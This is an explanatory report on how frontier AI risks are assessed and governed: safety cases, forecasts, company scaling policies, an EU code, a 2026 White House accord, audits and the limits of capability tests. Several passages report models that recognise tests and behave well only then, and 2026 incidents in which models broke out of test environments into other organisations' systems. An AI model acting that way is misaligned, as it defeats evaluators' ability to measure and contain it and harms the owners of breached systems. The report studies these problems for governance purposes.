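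### Safety cases and expert forecasts

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Several older industries use them. For the risk of ransomware, for example, a company might argue that its model rarely writes working malware, that filters stop most people who ask for it, and that staff would spot the remaining abusers quickly enough to cut them off. The evidence would include capability tests and attempts by hired experts to get round the filters.

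A reader can follow a safety case step by step, but the argument can seem more certain than it is. If the conclusion depends on three independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, there is an 86% chance that all three are. Some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an agreed limit for as long as the model is in use. So far a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used safety cases only for particular risks.

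Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems whose hazards they understood, and an argument about known hazards can't rule out unknown ones. The 1982 document that justified flying with the Space Shuttle's booster, for example, was easy to follow but left out the erosion that mattered.

When there is no historical data, analysts can ask specialists to estimate a probability directly or to fill in the missing numbers in a risk model. Little research has tested how well this works for frontier AI. Early Shuttle studies used the same technique and put the chance of booster failure at one in 100,000. Forecasters with good records, both human and AI, might do better than NASA's managers did, but they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

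### What companies and governments ask for

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Frameworks like this became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

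In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports, with procedures for outside review. A staff member who led the rewrite said that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the principle behind the new version.

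By July, Anthropic had issued four more revisions, for a total of nine versions in less than three years. At least one revision strengthened outside checks. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Still, critics who want to hold the company to its framework have to check which version applies.

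Companies can also release a model only to selected users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, to a small group of trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, and had then added another 150 organisations. Much less is known about companies' rules for using their own models internally. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and some researchers suspect that many companies have hardly any formal process for deciding when that is safe.

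The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, asks developers to model how harm could come about, monitor their models after release and explain why they went ahead with a release. Under some conditions they must also bring in independent assessors. They must estimate each major risk, but they can choose the format. A developer can give a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or another adequate format.

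In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend), have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

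The companies later agreed on 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal teams, hiring the auditors and publishing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

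| | Who makes the judgement | What the judgement looks like | Must it include a probability of harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company capability thresholds | The developer | The model is above or below a level | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer, sometimes with independent assessors | A score, matrix, probability distribution or other adequate format | No, but it can |
| White House accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | The controls work or they don't | No |

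The accord calls for auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, not how dangerous its models are. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company monitors its models as it said it would without estimating how likely a disaster is.

The accord also does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. She runs an audit firm that sells this kind of work, so she might benefit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but studies of early AI audits support her concern. They found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes stop the assessor from publishing bad results. Proposed remedies include paying for audits from a shared fund, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and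 giving auditors a legal right to publish.

Outside evaluators who can only type requests to an AI system and read its answers tend to miss risks they would find with access to its training data or inner workings. Developers fear that deeper access could leak their designs, while evaluators have reason to keep their tests secret from developers. No one has settled how to protect both the designs and the tests.

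### How much a test score reveals about harm

A capability test can understate what users will be able to do with a model. Testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than users will a few months later. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the score, and companies often publish too little detail for others to repeat the test.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. If last year's model solved 48 of the 50 hacking exercises and this year's solves 49, the company can't tell whether the new model is slightly or vastly better, because the exercises are too easy for both. The company then has to write harder ones, which makes scores difficult to compare from year to year. Realistic tests that involve many skilled people are slow and expensive, and in areas such as weapons research the tests themselves can be a security risk.

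Some recent models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of a certain kind of situation, but it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers would record misbehaviour 1% of the time. Scott's French peasants similarly made a window tax less accurate by altering their houses, although this took them years. Rost argues that the models' opacity differs from that of COMPAS, sentencing software with a secret formula. A court could fix COMPAS's opacity by ordering the company to disclose the formula, whereas full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs wouldn't reveal what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. Rost rated only six cases, with no second rater, and says they can't show whether capability or weak institutions caused the problems.

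Even an accurate score may not predict harm. Exercises have clear goals and a right answer, but real attacks are messier. Most tests also cover one model working alone, while attackers can combine several tools. An uplift study gets closer to predicting harm by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but it needs many participants. If 30 of 100 volunteers with the model complete a mock attack, compared with 20 of 100 without it, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to rule out chance. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often do too little of this work, including on cyberattacks.

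The best way to check assessments would be to compare them with what happened after release, but developers publish only high-level statistics about how people use their models, and public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. For the worst risks, there are almost no outcomes to count. That is weak evidence of safety, as the Shuttle's long run of safe flights before Challenger showed.

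Some outcomes are already available for checking risk estimates. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment. If the companies had published their estimates of the chance of such an escape before each test, outsiders could now begin to score those estimates. Cyberattacks are probably the best risk to start with, because they are common enough to count every year, although it is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI.

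Nobody has yet tested whether capability thresholds or quantitative risk models predict harm better, so developers who prefer thresholds may or may not be choosing legibility over accuracy. Quantitative models address the more relevant question, but some of their inputs are guesses, and a precise figure can hide that. Some risks are also hard to express as numbers, such as discrimination, which is difficult to capture in a single estimate, or loss of control over an AI system, for which there is no historical data.

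Adding the risks together is harder still. Engineers sometimes accept an increase in one risk if it comes with an equal or larger reduction in another, but it is unclear how a developer should weigh fraud against biological weapons. In their frameworks, companies mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain what to do if several are close to their limits.

### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

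Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, applies the word "legible" to safety problems rather than assessment methods. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai argues that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well do so despite an illegible one.

Suppose an advanced system has ten serious safety problems and its developer's leaders recognise six. They will release it once those six look solved. Researchers who solve the six a year sooner bring the release forward by a year, which leaves a year less to work on the other four. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, if the main aim is to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. Getting leaders to recognise one of the other four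 problems is almost as good as solving it, because they will then delay the release.

Some readers agreed and went further. One said that solutions to legible problems often make hidden problems worse, and that this does more harm than the lost time. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

Others distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something useful because of how badly someone else will react. Dai replied that many people in AI safety already accept a similar argument against making AI more capable. One critic thought the cases differed, because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that a more capable system also does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it.

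Dai also gave a counterargument that he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hidden problems can depend on visible ones, so researchers may need to learn to control today's models before they can control much more capable ones. Dai accepted that this could be true in some cases but asked whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader found the idea familiar and pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who chooses projects partly by asking what a company's own alignment plan would otherwise lack.

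The argument depends heavily on whether leaders wait to release models until visible safety problems are solved. Anthropic's original promise to pause fits Dai's assumption that they do, but its later decision to drop the promise counts against it. So do the break-outs of 2026. They made a safety problem about as visible as it could be, and the accord mentions models that hack into systems in unintended ways. But the companies responded by promising controls and audits, not by promising to stop releasing models until they had solved the problem. If leaders would release their models anyway, solving a visible problem removes a real danger without bringing the release forward much.

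Dai's point about what leaders can't see is more convincing. A company tests for the dangers on its list, and a board told that a model is below every threshold may conclude that the model is safe. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar worry about safety cases.

### Which methods are likely to be adopted

The six earlier cases suggested that institutions adopt a method because it is legible, protects them from blame, leaves status and control where they are, or fits the decision, or because someone with power requires it. Capability thresholds do well on all five counts. They give a yes or no when the company has to decide whether to proceed, and a board can understand the result without training in statistics. The developer sets the line and runs the test, so no one inside loses much control. Laws based on company frameworks will probably make thresholds harder to replace.

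Audits of safety controls should also spread quickly, because the White House is sponsoring them and a company that passes one can point to it if something goes wrong. The American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC already jointly offer a standard examination of security controls combined with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It is much less certain that these audits will change decisions. That probably depends on whether auditors can publish bad findings and whether board committees can delay a release.

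Safety cases will probably become more common for particular risks, since written arguments suit boards and officials, but few companies are likely to write one for a whole model. Time horizons should remain popular with journalists and forecasters because a four-hour task is easy to understand, but they don't correspond to any particular decision about safety. Expert forecasts will probably be consulted rarely, as crowd forecasts were in the intelligence agencies.

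Quantitative models of harm face the most resistance. Critics and plaintiffs can use a published 1% yearly chance of a disaster against a company much more easily than a report that the risk is "below the threshold". NASA's managers stopped work on the Apollo estimates for much the same reason. Nuclear regulators came to use probabilities only after a reactor accident and outside inquiries. On this evidence, developers will use quantitative models mostly in private, and mostly for cyberattacks, until a regulator or an insurer insists on seeing the results.

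The EU's code of practice is a good test of this prediction because it lets developers describe risks in words or numbers. If most of them give probabilities and sums of money by the end of 2027, even though "moderate" would have satisfied the code, fear of blame is a weaker motive than the earlier cases suggest. The prediction would also be wrong if a company delayed an AI model that was below all its thresholds because a risk model showed an unacceptable probability of harm, though no law required the delay.

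Scoring thresholds and quantitative models against the cyberattacks that follow each release would also help. If the quantitative models clearly did better and developers switched to them within a year or two, as the National Hurricane Center did with DeepMind's model, that would mean developers had mainly lacked evidence. If they kept their thresholds anyway, blame and control would be much more likely explanations.
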